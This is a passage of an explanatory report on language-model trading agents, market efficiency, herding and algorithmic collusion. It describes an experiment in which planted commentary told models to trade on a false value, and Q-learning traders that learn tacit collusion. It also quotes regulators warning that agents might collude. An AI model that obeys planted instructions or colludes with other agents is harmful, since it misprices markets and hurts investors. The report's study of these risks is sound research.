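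The rankings have not been stable either. Grok lost 45% in Alpha Arena's first season, but a newer version did best in the next. DeepSeek came second in the first season and last in Hong Kong. Qwen won both contests, but if all ten models in Hong Kong had been equally good, it would still have had a one-in-ten chance of winning again.

Poor results don't prove that agents can't trade well. The first Alpha Arena season gave models no news, so they couldn't use their main advantage, the ability to read. DX Terminal Pro charged 2.3% per trade, so an agent that bought and then sold had to gain more than 4.5% to break even. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund with private research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, points out that anyone whose agent starts making money will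 probably keep quiet about it.

Comparing agents with other traders is more useful than ranking models, but agents haven't come out ahead so far. In one week of August 2026, 15% of agents on a later service from the makers of DX Terminal Pro made money, against 53% of a sample of human traders on the exchange whose prices the service used. Most of the agents traded with practice money, and the human sample came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. None of Wang's 91 test runs, which covered a rising market, a falling one and a crash, earned reliably more than its exposure to the market and to broad investment styles would explain. But Wang used small and mid-size models, so stronger ones may do better.

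### Orders carry no label

None of these figures measures the share of trades that language models decide. Japan's regulator can measure fast traders' share because those traders have to register, but nobody can do the same for language-model agents. Exchange data record an order's price, quantity and time, and sometimes the firm that sent it, but not whether a language model chose the trade.

Language-model agents also leave few traces for researchers to look for. High-frequency traders send and cancel orders faster than any person could, but an agent that buys 120 shares leaves the same record as a person who does the same. If a large fund's agent decides to buy 500,000 shares, the fund will probably give the order to a conventional program that splits it up, as it would for a human manager. Barton and colleagues know which trades came from agents because they have the service's logs. On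 a public blockchain, anyone can see what an account traded, but not whether a person or a model controls it.

Even a label on orders placed by language models would miss investors who buy shares on a chatbot's advice, because they place the orders themselves. If prices respond to news faster in 2026 than they did in 2022, no one could tell from the orders alone whether language models are the reason.

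## The case that language models make prices more informative

Language models could make prices more informative by making it much cheaper to read company filings and news. A fund that follows 3,000 companies can't have people study all of these documents, so some facts are public for days before anyone trades on them. This should happen most at small companies, where the likely profit may not pay for an analyst's time. If a model can do the reading for almost nothing, investors should find more of these facts, and the profit from reading should shrink as their trades correct the price.

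Language models have made it cheap to read the news. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, used a small GPT model to sort news articles by the kind of event they reported, at about $0.0002 an article. They then trained a much smaller program to imitate it on a laptop. Labelling 4.57 million articles cost them $156 in language-model fees.

In the Grossman-Stiglitz example, cutting the cost of research by 99% would raise ρ², which measures how much of the discoverable information is in the price, from 0.89 to 0.999. But research also includes work that reading company filings can't replace, such as counting the lorries that leave a company's warehouses.

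### Quick readers and slow readers

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, turn this argument into a model. In it, some traders understand a piece of news at once, while others understand only part of it and work out the rest later. The price is a weighted average of what each trader thinks the share is worth.

Suppose news makes a $50 share worth $51. Half of the traders see this immediately, and the other half at first put the value at $50.20. If the price is the average of all the traders' valuations, it goes to $50.60, then rises to $51 as the slow traders catch up. An investor with a good language model can buy at $50.60 and gain 40 cents. If half of the slow traders start using the same model, the price goes straight to $50.80 and the gain falls to 20 cents. If they all use it, the price goes straight to $51 and the gain disappears.

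The language model also has to value the share accurately enough. One that valued it at $50.40 would lead its user to sell just before the price rose. Even when many people use good models, some of the gap can remain, because random trading by others might move the price the wrong way first, making it risky to bet on the correction.

### What ChatGPT's readings of headlines predicted

To test the theory, Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They asked it whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana. A commercial sentiment program scored this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it bad, because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

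The researchers then simulated a simple strategy that each day bought shares with good overnight news at the opening price, bet against those with bad news, and closed every position at the end of the day. Most of the reaction to the news had already happened by the open. GPT-4's answers matched the direction of that first move on 93% of days, but only someone who knew the news in advance could have profited from it. Prices then kept moving in the same direction during the day, and the strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. About three-quarters of this came from the bets against shares with bad news.

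As the theory predicts, the profits were largest at the smallest companies and on news that is harder to interpret. For most companies, the return between the open and the close was about 0.17 percentage points higher with a good score than with a bad one. For the smallest companies, it was 0.98 points higher. Prices had fully absorbed earnings reports and clinical trial results by the open, but they kept moving after reports of insiders' share dealings, which are harder to interpret. Trading on scores from older models such as GPT-1 and GPT-2 lost money on the same headlines, so the result seems to depend on understanding the text.

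Trading costs could easily eliminate the profit. The strategy replaced almost all of its positions every day, both the purchases and the bets against shares. If opening and closing a position cost 10 basis points, the strategy would have spent about 19 of the 34 basis points it earned each day. At 20 basis points, it lost money. Shares in small companies usually cost more to trade, so prices stayed wrong mainly where correcting them cost the most. Even if reading cost nothing, these errors would remain, because nobody gains by correcting a price that is wrong by less than the cost of trading.

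### Did the profits fall because people used ChatGPT?

Lopez-Lira and Tang find that the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell over time. This ratio divides a strategy's average return above the interest rate by how much the return varies.

| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

The theory predicts this if investors were adopting language models, but almost all of the largest fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. Some funds were already using earlier models, but probably too few to explain such a large fall.

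The figures are also imprecise. A Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2 when measured over three months and about 1.5 when measured over five. The last figure in the table is therefore not reliably different from zero, or from the one before it. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link to adoption "suggestive" and say that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

### When the model already knows what happened

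These results would mean little if GPT-4's training data had included the outcomes, a problem called look-ahead bias. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks a new model whether a 2024 headline about a drug trial was good news. If the model was trained on articles reporting that the share price later doubled, it may answer "good" because of those articles. The test would then overstate how much the model could help an investor trade on tomorrow's news, since the outcome of that news can't be in its training data.

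Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided this problem by using a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, just before their first headlines. This is harder with newer models, because less time has passed since their training ended and developers often don't disclose what they trained on. Many researchers instead remove company names from the news and hope the model won't recognise the company.

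Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether models can still identify companies in anonymized news. They removed names, dates and price changes from 400 sets of news items and asked models to choose the right company from four of similar size in the same industry. Commercial models picked correctly in 62% to 74% of cases. Guessing from how much news each company usually gets, without reading the text, would have been right 28% of the time. Details left in the text, such as a store count or a profit forecast, can identify a company even without its name.

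A model may recognise a company without remembering what its shares did, so one that passes this test may still make forecasts that don't rely on memory. But hiding names clearly doesn't guarantee this. It is safer to collect the model's forecasts before the outcome occurs, or to use only news published after its training ended.

### Two tests from 2026 that seem to disagree

Dehkordi and colleagues also ran one of the strictest tests so far of whether language models can predict returns. They pre-registered it, fixing their hypotheses and methods in writing before seeing the results, and kept the prices for the test period locked until the analysis was final. The test covered S&P 500 companies from January to July 2026. At 9:15 each morning, 15 minutes before the market opened, language models read the overnight news and estimated how each share would perform. The models were "decision models",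 which return probabilities for set questions instead of writing text.

The main measure was the information coefficient, the correlation between a model's ranking of the shares on a given day and their ranking by how far they moved. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a useless one. Three commercial models averaged 0.074 to 0.077 for the move from the previous close to the open, and about zero for the move from the open to the close.

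Even the first result may not be a forecast, because trading in these shares starts at 4 a.m. and part of the overnight move had already happened when the models read the news. Either way, an investor who traded on the models' readings at the open would have made no measurable gain.

The results for a fourth model, which the researchers trained themselves on financial news, show why they took such precautions. In the last quarter of 2025, the model appeared to predict price moves after the open, with a coefficient of 0.054. In the locked test, the coefficient fell to 0.010, which isn't reliably different from zero.

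Chen and Pu (2026) found more encouraging results in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. From April 2025 to January 2026, they had an AI agent search the live web every night for information on about 1,000 large American companies and score each company's shares from −5 to 5. Look-ahead bias was impossible because the agent scored the shares before the returns occurred. The 20 highest-scoring shares gained about 50% over the period, compared with 26% for the index. The lowest-scoring shares did about as well as the market.

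Chen and Pu report in their main text that the top 20 earned 0.184% a day more than their exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. In their tables, the figure is 0.334%. They describe the draft as preliminary, so the exact size is tentative, but trading costs alone wouldn't eliminate either figure. A little over half of the portfolio changed each day, and the spreads on these shares were about 2 basis points, so paying the spread would have cost only about 1 basis point a day.

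| | Lopez-Lira and Tang | Chen and Pu | Dehkordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,123, many of them small | About 1,000 large ones | S&P 500 |
| Period | October 2021–May 2024 | April 2025–January 2026 | January–July 2026 |
| What the model read | Headlines | Whatever it found online | News with names removed |
| Main holding period | Open to close | Open to next open | Open to close |
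| Profit after costs | Yes at 10 basis points per round trip, no at 20 | Yes for the top 20 shares | None that held up |

The findings of the two 2026 studies conflict less than they seem to. Across all 1,000 companies, Chen and Pu also found no correlation between the agent's scores and the next day's returns. The profit came only from the very top of the ranking. Their agent could also look for facts it had not been given, while the decision models saw at most six news items per company. Chen and Pu held shares overnight, so some of their gains may come from the following night's news.

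The gain from the top 20 is also open to doubt. Chen and Pu weighted the shares by company value, so a few giant companies could account for much of it, and 158 trading days is a short record. When Dehkordi and colleagues tested their models' most confident forecasts separately, they still found no reliable gain after the open. But with only seven months of data, they could easily have missed a small effect.

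*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) adds some support for the optimists. Kirtac tested models on news published after their training data ended, with a sample that extended well beyond the S&P 500. A strategy based on Meta's Llama 3 stayed profitable after costs of 5 basis points. The model's advantage was largest for articles with complicated language, where counting positive and negative words gives the wrong answer. This fits the idea that investors react slowly to text that is hard to read.

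### What a profit or its absence tells us

When a model's reading of public news predicts returns, prices do not fully reflect that news. Profits like those in Chen and Pu's study are therefore evidence that markets are still inefficient, even though they come from technology that is supposed to make markets more efficient. If the theory is right, the profits would disappear once many investors copied the strategy.

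When a language model's reading of the news doesn't predict later price changes, as in the S&P 500 after the open, prices already reflected the news. Language models could have caused this, but so could older news-reading programs or people trading before the open. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that prices of the largest third of companies already showed no delayed reaction to bad news in 2021–2024. The lack of profit in 2026 may therefore mean only that large companies' prices are as efficient as they were before.

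It would be more useful to repeat the headline test on small companies in 2026, because the profit there had been large. A fall in that profit could still have other causes, so researchers have studied ChatGPT outages, when many investors lose access to the same model at once.

These studies also test efficiency more than informativeness, because they mostly measure what happens after the news is out. To show that language models make prices more informative, researchers could check whether share prices now reflect more of the news in an earnings report before it is published, as Weller did for algorithmic trading. Language models could plausibly have this effect by reading documents better, for example by connecting a supplier's filing with a customer's coming results.

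### Cheap reading can also produce false patterns

*The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026) argues that cheaper research could make some prices less accurate. When research was expensive, investors tested a few ideas they had good reason to believe, but now they can test thousands. If someone tests 10,000 worthless signals and accepts any whose results would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about 500 will pass.

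Trading can then make a false pattern look true. Suppose several funds find that shares coincidentally rose in the past when chief executives used the word "disciplined" on earnings calls. They all buy after the next such call, which pushes the price up. The pattern seems to have worked again, so more funds start trading on it. Until the buying stops and the price falls back, the price is further from the share's value than if nobody had analysed the call.

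Dehkordi and colleagues provide evidence for the first half of this argument. After their main test, they searched 75 combinations of models and conditions for ones that predicted price moves after the market opened. Eight seemed to do so in both earlier periods. In the 2026 data, five of the eight reversed direction, and none made money after costs. The second half, that trading makes the pattern briefly true, remains theoretical.

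Older theory offers a good reply to this objection. People who trade on worthless signals are noise traders, even if they think they are informed. In Kyle's model and the Grossman-Stiglitz model, extra noise draws in enough informed trading to keep prices just as accurate. But both models assume that noise is random. If many funds get the same false signal from the same language model, betting against them could be expensive for as long as they keep buying.

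Investors can also protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence when they have tried more signals. Simonian thinks this is harder with language models, because developers keep updating them. A fund might need two years of results to know whether a model's signals work, and by then that model may no longer be available. The fund can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed copy of the model, but it would then be using an older model. In Simonian's revised version of the Grossman-Stiglitz argument, prices stay imperfect because checking which signals are real costs money, even when finding signals is free.

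The same report gives reasons to doubt that making documents easier to read will put all investors on an equal footing. Lopez-Lira and Tang expect chatbots to help slow readers most, because anyone can ask a question in plain English. Simonian agrees that models narrow the gap in understanding public documents. But large firms can also run them on private data that other investors can't buy, and a model can't give a private investor the contacts or years of experience that help a professional judge a company's managers.

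## The case that language-model traders make the same mistakes

Investors who use language models will sometimes misread the news, as other investors do, but this needn't make prices less accurate if their mistakes differ. Suppose 100 investors each estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically wrong by $2. If their errors are unrelated, the high estimates mostly offset the low ones, and the average is typically wrong by only 20 cents. But if all 100 use models that overlook the same lawsuit, their estimates will all be too high, and averaging them won't remove the shared error.

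Critics worry that this second case will become common as more investors rely on a few similar models. They call it herding, which means many investors trading the same way at the same time, whether they copy each other or follow the same model. But if they all buy a share because it really is too cheap, herding brings the price to the right level sooner.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

For N traders whose errors are equally large on average,

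variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then dividing by N². The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't depend on N. If ρ were 0.5 in the example, the average of 100 estimates would typically be wrong by $1.42, and the average of a million by $1.41.

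Ross, So and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave the models hypothetical market situations and recorded how much each model bought or sold. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, buying because of the $20 gap moves the price toward $120. Any part of the trade that the gap doesn't explain, such as extra buying because the price has been rising, counts as the error.

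A single model's error had a variance of 0.021, and the part that never cancels was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of models | Variance if errors were unrelated | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

Going from one model to eight removes a little under half of the variance, and going from eight to a thousand removes hardly any more.

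Using models from different developers reduces only some kinds of shared error. Suppose 30% of the variance in traders' errors comes from habits that all copies of a model share, 20% from things that affect every trader, such as a misleading news report, and 50% from factors specific to each trader. The errors of two traders using the same model then have a correlation of 0.5, which falls to 0.2 if their models are unrelated, because they still read the same news. The software around a model can be another shared influence, like the top-three list that swayed the agents Barton and colleagues studied.

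### Do stronger models trade more alike?

In their first experiment, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then compared the errors of all 21 pairs of models. Errors were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher scores on general ability tests unrelated to finance. Pairs from the same developer did not reliably make more similar errors than other pairs. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more developers would not address the main cause of shared errors.

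The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and are not independent observations. Each model appears in six pairs, so one weak model with erratic answers would lower six correlations. The result about developers has even less support, since at most three of the 21 pairs could have come from the same developer. Most of the models were also small and cheap, so the trend may not continue among the strongest ones.

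The experiment may also count good decisions as errors. Recent price movements and analysts' opinions can be useful information, so two good models may both be right to buy slightly more when analysts are optimistic, but the method treats this as a correlated error. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such trades can be well reasoned. Stronger models probably also answer more consistently, and less random variation makes any two models look more alike, even if their biases are no more similar than those of weaker models.

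The researchers averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, which removes still more of the randomness. A live agent usually acts on one answer, which can vary from run to run, as Wang's tests showed. So the experiment gives some evidence that stronger models trade more alike, but it doesn't establish that they make the same mistakes.

### Simulated markets with good and bad information

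The second experiment tested how similar trading affects prices. In a simulated market for one asset, the true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through, and fell to $90 two thirds of the way through. Some traders were language models, and the rest were noise traders. The models saw the current price, recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the asset's value.

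As models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When only models traded, the average gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest general ability but left the largest gap, because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong. The models' similar behaviour did no harm here because they were all following good information.

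In the third experiment, the researchers added eight pieces of market commentary to every model's input in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and every order still pushed the price towards the true value. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to trade on the lower figure.

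Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100. A trader that accepts the commentary thinks the asset is worth $84 to $90 and sells when it should buy. With only models trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Gemini's orders went in the right direction 68% of the time, Haiku's 54% and Sonnet's only 42%, so Sonnet's orders usually pushed the price away from the true value.

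This result is a useful warning about false information, but the test was unusually harsh. No comment defended the displayed value, and the commentary included an instruction to ignore it. The models may have been following that instruction more than misjudging evidence. People given the same unanimous advice might also have sold, but the experiment had no human traders for comparison.

The size of the reported effect is also puzzling. Noise traders have no tendency to push the price up or down, so with these changes in value their average error should be at least about $10. Traders who fully believed the commentary would leave the price about $28 too low on average, which is roughly three times the noise traders' error rather than the reported five to seven. Either the models kept selling well below the price that the commentary justified, or the noise traders' errors were smaller than this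 reasoning predicts.

Noise traders are a poor benchmark for the second experiment as well. Almost anyone with a roughly correct estimate of value will price an asset better than people who trade at random. The relevant comparison for real markets is with analysts and fund managers, whom language models might replace.

Informed investors would also limit the damage from false commentary. If the price fell to $87 while the true value was $120, a fund that had done its own research could buy from the models and make $33 a share once the price recovered. Nobody in the simulation could do this, and it had no fast traders. But it also left out some dangers. Its market maker always quoted a spread of 0.5%, whereas real market makers often withdraw when prices are falling quickly.

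Each simulated market contained only one kind of model, so the experiments don't test whether a mixture would be safer. They also don't link the rising correlation in the first experiment to the bad prices in the third, because the false commentary would have misled quite different models too. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times in the second experiment and three times in the third. Unlike real investors, their agents all started with the same cash and holdings, which made them run out of money or shares at similar moments.

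### Evidence that models disagree

Models don't always react to real news the same way. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave models from six providers 133,867 headlines about 3,895 American companies from 2023 and 2024. They asked each model whether the news was good or bad for the share price over the next day, week and month. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news good for the next day's price and two rated it bad.

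The six models disagreed more about the next week than about the next day. All six gave the same answer on at least half of the headlines when asked about the next day, but on at most a quarter when asked about the next week.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the disagreement is systematic, because different models focus on different causes and effects. For example, Google's and Mistral's models tended to rate technological changes as good for a company, while Anthropic's tended to rate them as bad. The evidence comes from the models' written explanations of the 1,000 most disputed headlines in each year. But a model that answered "good" would probably give a different explanation from one that answered "bad" anyway, so differences between explanations don't prove much.

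Differences in training can't explain all of the disagreement. Two of the six providers, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service, supplied the same model, GPT-4o mini, but gave opposite answers about the AMC sale. Small differences in the surrounding software, or chance, must explain that case. This is reassuring for anyone worried about herding, because even investors with the same model won't always get the same advice.

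Disagreement can distort prices too. Suppose half of investors think a share is worth $52 and the other half think $48. If the pessimists can't easily bet against the share, the optimists' buying keeps the price close to $52. The price falls later, when the good news the optimists expected doesn't arrive. The economist Edward Miller made this argument in 1977, and Cheng and colleagues find a pattern that fits it. When disagreement between models was one standard deviation higher, returns were 0.12 percentage points lower over the rest of the following week and 0.33 points lower over the rest of the month. Trading volume the next day was about 4% higher relative to its usual level.

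It's harder to show that the models caused any of this. Ambiguous headlines divide people as well as models, so the models' answers may only reflect which news was hard to interpret. Most of the models didn't come out until 2024, so they couldn't have guided trades in 2023, although investors could have used earlier versions. The best evidence of a causal role is that the link with returns over the following week was 67% weaker around ChatGPT outages.

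These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Models whose answers have a correlation of 0.48 can still often disagree, and a headline with no clear meaning is harder to agree on than a table that includes the asset's estimated value. Cheng and colleagues also used small models. If stronger models give more similar answers, as Ross and colleagues suggest, investors using today's best models may disagree less than these results imply. Neither study observed investors acting on a model's advice, so neither can show whether private investors herd. Researchers have studied that question through the outages.

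### Could the danger grow faster than adoption?

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, argue that shared errors could suddenly become dangerous as more investors adopt AI. They start from Kyle's model and add traders whose AI systems share some of their errors. They also assume a wrong price can change what a company is worth. For example, if these traders wrongly sell a company's shares, lenders may see the falling price and charge the company more to borrow, which makes it worth less. The AI systems then learn from the new data, and their users sell again.

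Let r be the share of an error that returns in the next round. An error of $1 eventually grows to

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

which is $1.25 if r is 0.2, $1.67 if r is 0.4, and $5 if r is 0.8. In Meng and Chen's model,

r = φρβ/λ

where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ measures how much error their systems share, β is how strongly prices affect company values, and λ is price impact. If doubling the number of AI users raised r from 0.2 to 0.4, the extra loss would rise from 25% to 67%. In the model, r rises even faster than adoption because λ falls as more investors use AI. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger.

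The spiral depends on feedback from prices to company values. Without that feedback (β = 0), shared errors still make prices noisier. The estimate of β, 0.28, comes from how long gaps between prices and company values last. Gaps can also last because investors learn slowly, and Meng and Chen say their method can't separate the two explanations.

Another problem is that Meng and Chen describe the fall in λ as a loss of market depth, but in Kyle's model a lower λ means a deeper market. It isn't clear why a deeper market should be more fragile. Even with λ fixed, the formula for growing errors makes the danger rise faster than adoption, so this problem affects how steeply the danger rises more than whether it rises.

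The supporting data provide little evidence about language models. Meng and Chen studied large American investment managers' quarterly holdings reports and found that portfolios became slightly more alike between 2013 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month before that period ended. Quarter-end holdings also can't show whether funds bought or sold at the same moment.

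In their model, investors who rely on AI also gradually lose the skill to judge companies themselves. The simulated investors took about eight years to move to AI and more than fifteen to move back. A rule limiting how much investors could rely on AI reduced volatility by 26%, more than any other single rule tested. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly people lose their skills, but they suggest a danger that an investor choosing a model for its accuracy might overlook.

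### What regulators have concluded

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, warned about herding in November 2024. Its report, quoted in Investment Executive, said that common models and data could "lead to increased correlations in trading, lending and pricing", and so amplify market stress. The International Monetary Fund identified a similar risk that year, according to Meng and Chen.

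The FSB's next report, in October 2025, was about how authorities can monitor AI. It focused particularly on financial firms' reliance on a small number of suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB issues fourth AI report*, 2025). The board still found "little empirical evidence" about how AI-driven correlations affect markets (Insurance Journal, 2025).

In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about the risks from frontier AI models and from growing leverage, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Leverage matters for herding because investors who have borrowed heavily may have to sell when prices fall, regardless of their models' output. The FSB has also published 12 recommended practices for financial firms that adopt AI, covering matters such as testing and management oversight, but a firm could test its model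 thoroughly and still make the same trades as its rivals.

Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning in November and added that agents might collude or threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

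The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. It also warns that common technologies and suppliers are making the financial system more interconnected. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that agents could collectively cause trouble even if each did what its owner intended. The Bank is studying this with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which uses simulated markets where AI agents manage portfolios.

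The committee thinks that financial firms still make limited use of agents in the functions that matter most for stability. Business Quarter reports that in an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 22% of firms had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so even fewer firms may let agents trade freely. But 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made, and people can also herd if they approve the same advice.

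## The case that learning algorithms stop competing

Traders can also make prices less accurate by being too cautious. Suppose two traders both know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and that every unit they buy raises the price by $1. (In a real market, this price impact would itself depend on how the traders behave.)

| | Units each buys | Price rises by | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
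| They compete | 4 | $8 | $16 |
| They act as a cartel | 3 | $6 | $18 |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

When both buy 4, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Both would earn more if they bought 3, but then either could make $20.25 in a single round by buying 4.5. So the cartel lasts only if something deters each trader from doing that. If the other trader responds by competing again, both go back to earning $16 a round, and after two such rounds the trader who bought 4.5 has lost more than the $2.25 it gained.

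Economists call this tacit collusion when the traders never agreed to it. In Kyle's model with two insiders, it leaves the price half of the way to the asset's value instead of two-thirds. Such collusion is hard to sustain because traders usually see prices but not each other's orders. If one trader buys more than its share and the price rises by $7.50 instead of $6, the other can detect this only if noise traders rarely cause a difference that large.

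Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, writes that regulators have generally assumed people can't collude without communicating. Programs that learn by trial and error might be able to. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls such tacit collusion the leading concern these programs raise for how markets work.

### How Q-learning works

Most of the research on this question uses Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each action it could take. Each entry is an estimate of all the profit, now and later, that would follow from taking that action in that situation. After every round the program updates one entry:

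new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ is how much a dollar next round counts relative to a dollar now.

Suppose α is 0.01 and ρ is 0.95. Earning $18 a round forever is then worth $360, and $16 a round is worth $320. A program whose estimate for an order of 4.5 units is $360 places the order and makes $20.25. But the high price leads to a situation in which the best estimate is only $320, so the order turns out to be worth $20.25 plus 95% of $320, or $324.25. The new estimate is 99% of $360 plus 1% of $324.25, or $359.64. If this keeps happening, the estimate falls towards $324.25 and the program stops placing the order, even though it has no information about who its rival is or whether it has one.

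The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Early on it also picks many actions at random to try them all, and it does this less and less over time.

### Two ways to end up trading less

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning programs into an extended version of Kyle's market. Each round has a new asset, and both programs know exactly what it will be worth when the round ends. They trade with noise traders, a market maker, and a group of investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. Each program chooses among 15 order sizes, using only the asset's value and the previous round's price and value. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and continued each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

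The programs' profits were high when there was very little noise or a great deal of it, and lower in between, but they always exceeded what competing traders would earn. Goldstein's summary is therefore a little too strong in describing collusion as absent at intermediate noise levels.

With little noise, the programs earned about 10% more than competing traders, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. It made more money in that round and its rival made less. In the next round both traded aggressively, and both did badly. The same thing happened when an unexpected outside order moved the price far enough. When the researchers stopped the programs from using the previous price, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that it depended on the programs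 reacting to past prices.

Dou and colleagues explain how two trading programs can learn to act as if they were threatening each other, even though neither has any notion of a threat. While both are still choosing at random, large orders look best, so both start out placing large orders whatever the last price was. This keeps prices high and profits low. Each program gradually learns that placing a large order after a moderate price leads back to these low profits, and it lowers its estimate for that order until a small order looks better. From then on, both place small orders after moderate prices and large orders after high ones. This looks like a truce backed by a threat, though the programs have only learned which order to place after each price.

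With a lot of noise, bad luck produces the same restraint. Suppose both traders in the example buy 4 units and noise traders buy 20 in the same round. The price rises by $28 and each trader loses $64. If they had bought 3 units each, each would have lost $42. After a loss like that, a program lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the lucky order until its estimate comes back down. Over many rounds, the programs abandon aggressive strategies because those strategies have the most variable results.

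Dou and colleagues call collusion through threats "artificial intelligence" and collusion caused by this learning bias "artificial stupidity". The two kinds of collusion respond differently to changes in the market.

| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Why the programs hold back | Large orders set off aggressive trading in the next round | Unlucky losses made them drop large orders |
| Rival's response when one program trades more | Trades more in the next round | None |
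| Effect of slightly more noise on their extra profit | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | Extra profit rises | Hardly any |
| Who loses to the two programs, which earn about 54 each | Investors who ignore news lose about 108 | Investors who ignore news lose about 88 and noise traders about 20 |

Threats work only when the noise is tiny. The model's formulas imply that a typical order from one of the programs was around 100 units, while the noise in the quiet market was typically 0.1. Threats remained the main mechanism only up to a noise level of about 3 units. In Kyle's original model, the insider's orders are typically as large as the noise, so the learning bias is the more realistic of the two mechanisms.

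Threats of punishment also require many investors who ignore news. When the researchers made this group small, which brings the market close to Kyle's, the programs never punished each other at any noise level, leaving only the learning bias to keep them from competing.

Tran and Yu (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, using their own programs in a market like Kyle's. They copied a running market exactly, forced one Q-learning program in the copy to trade more, and compared the two versions afterward. The rival did not react, and the program that traded more increased its profit. A program that was set to maximize only its current-round profit, and so could not be deterred by anything that came later, limited its trading even more. With much less noise, the rival reacted weakly, but trading more was still profitable.

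### What the restraint does to prices

In the two-trader example, capturing three-quarters of the cartel's extra profit would bring each trader's total profit to $17.50. Each would buy 3.5 units, so the price would rise by $7 instead of $8. The extra profit and the effect on the price are both modest, but investors would bear them on every trade.

Dou and colleagues found that collusion made prices less informative and less accurate. They measured informativeness by dividing the variance of informed traders' orders by the variance of noise traders' orders. Cutting informed traders' total order from 8 units to 7 would reduce this ratio by about 23%.

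Liquidity also fell. When informed traders place smaller orders in a quiet market, each unit of net buying is a sign of bigger news, so the market maker has a reason to move the price further. Other investors then pay more to trade, even though the informed traders are less aggressive. Less trading by informed traders therefore doesn't always reduce adverse selection or make trades cheaper.

Collusion could increase research, though, because it makes information more profitable. The programs in the simulations get their information for free, so the results can't show whether higher profits would pay for enough extra research to make up for the smaller orders.

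### Programs that plan ahead

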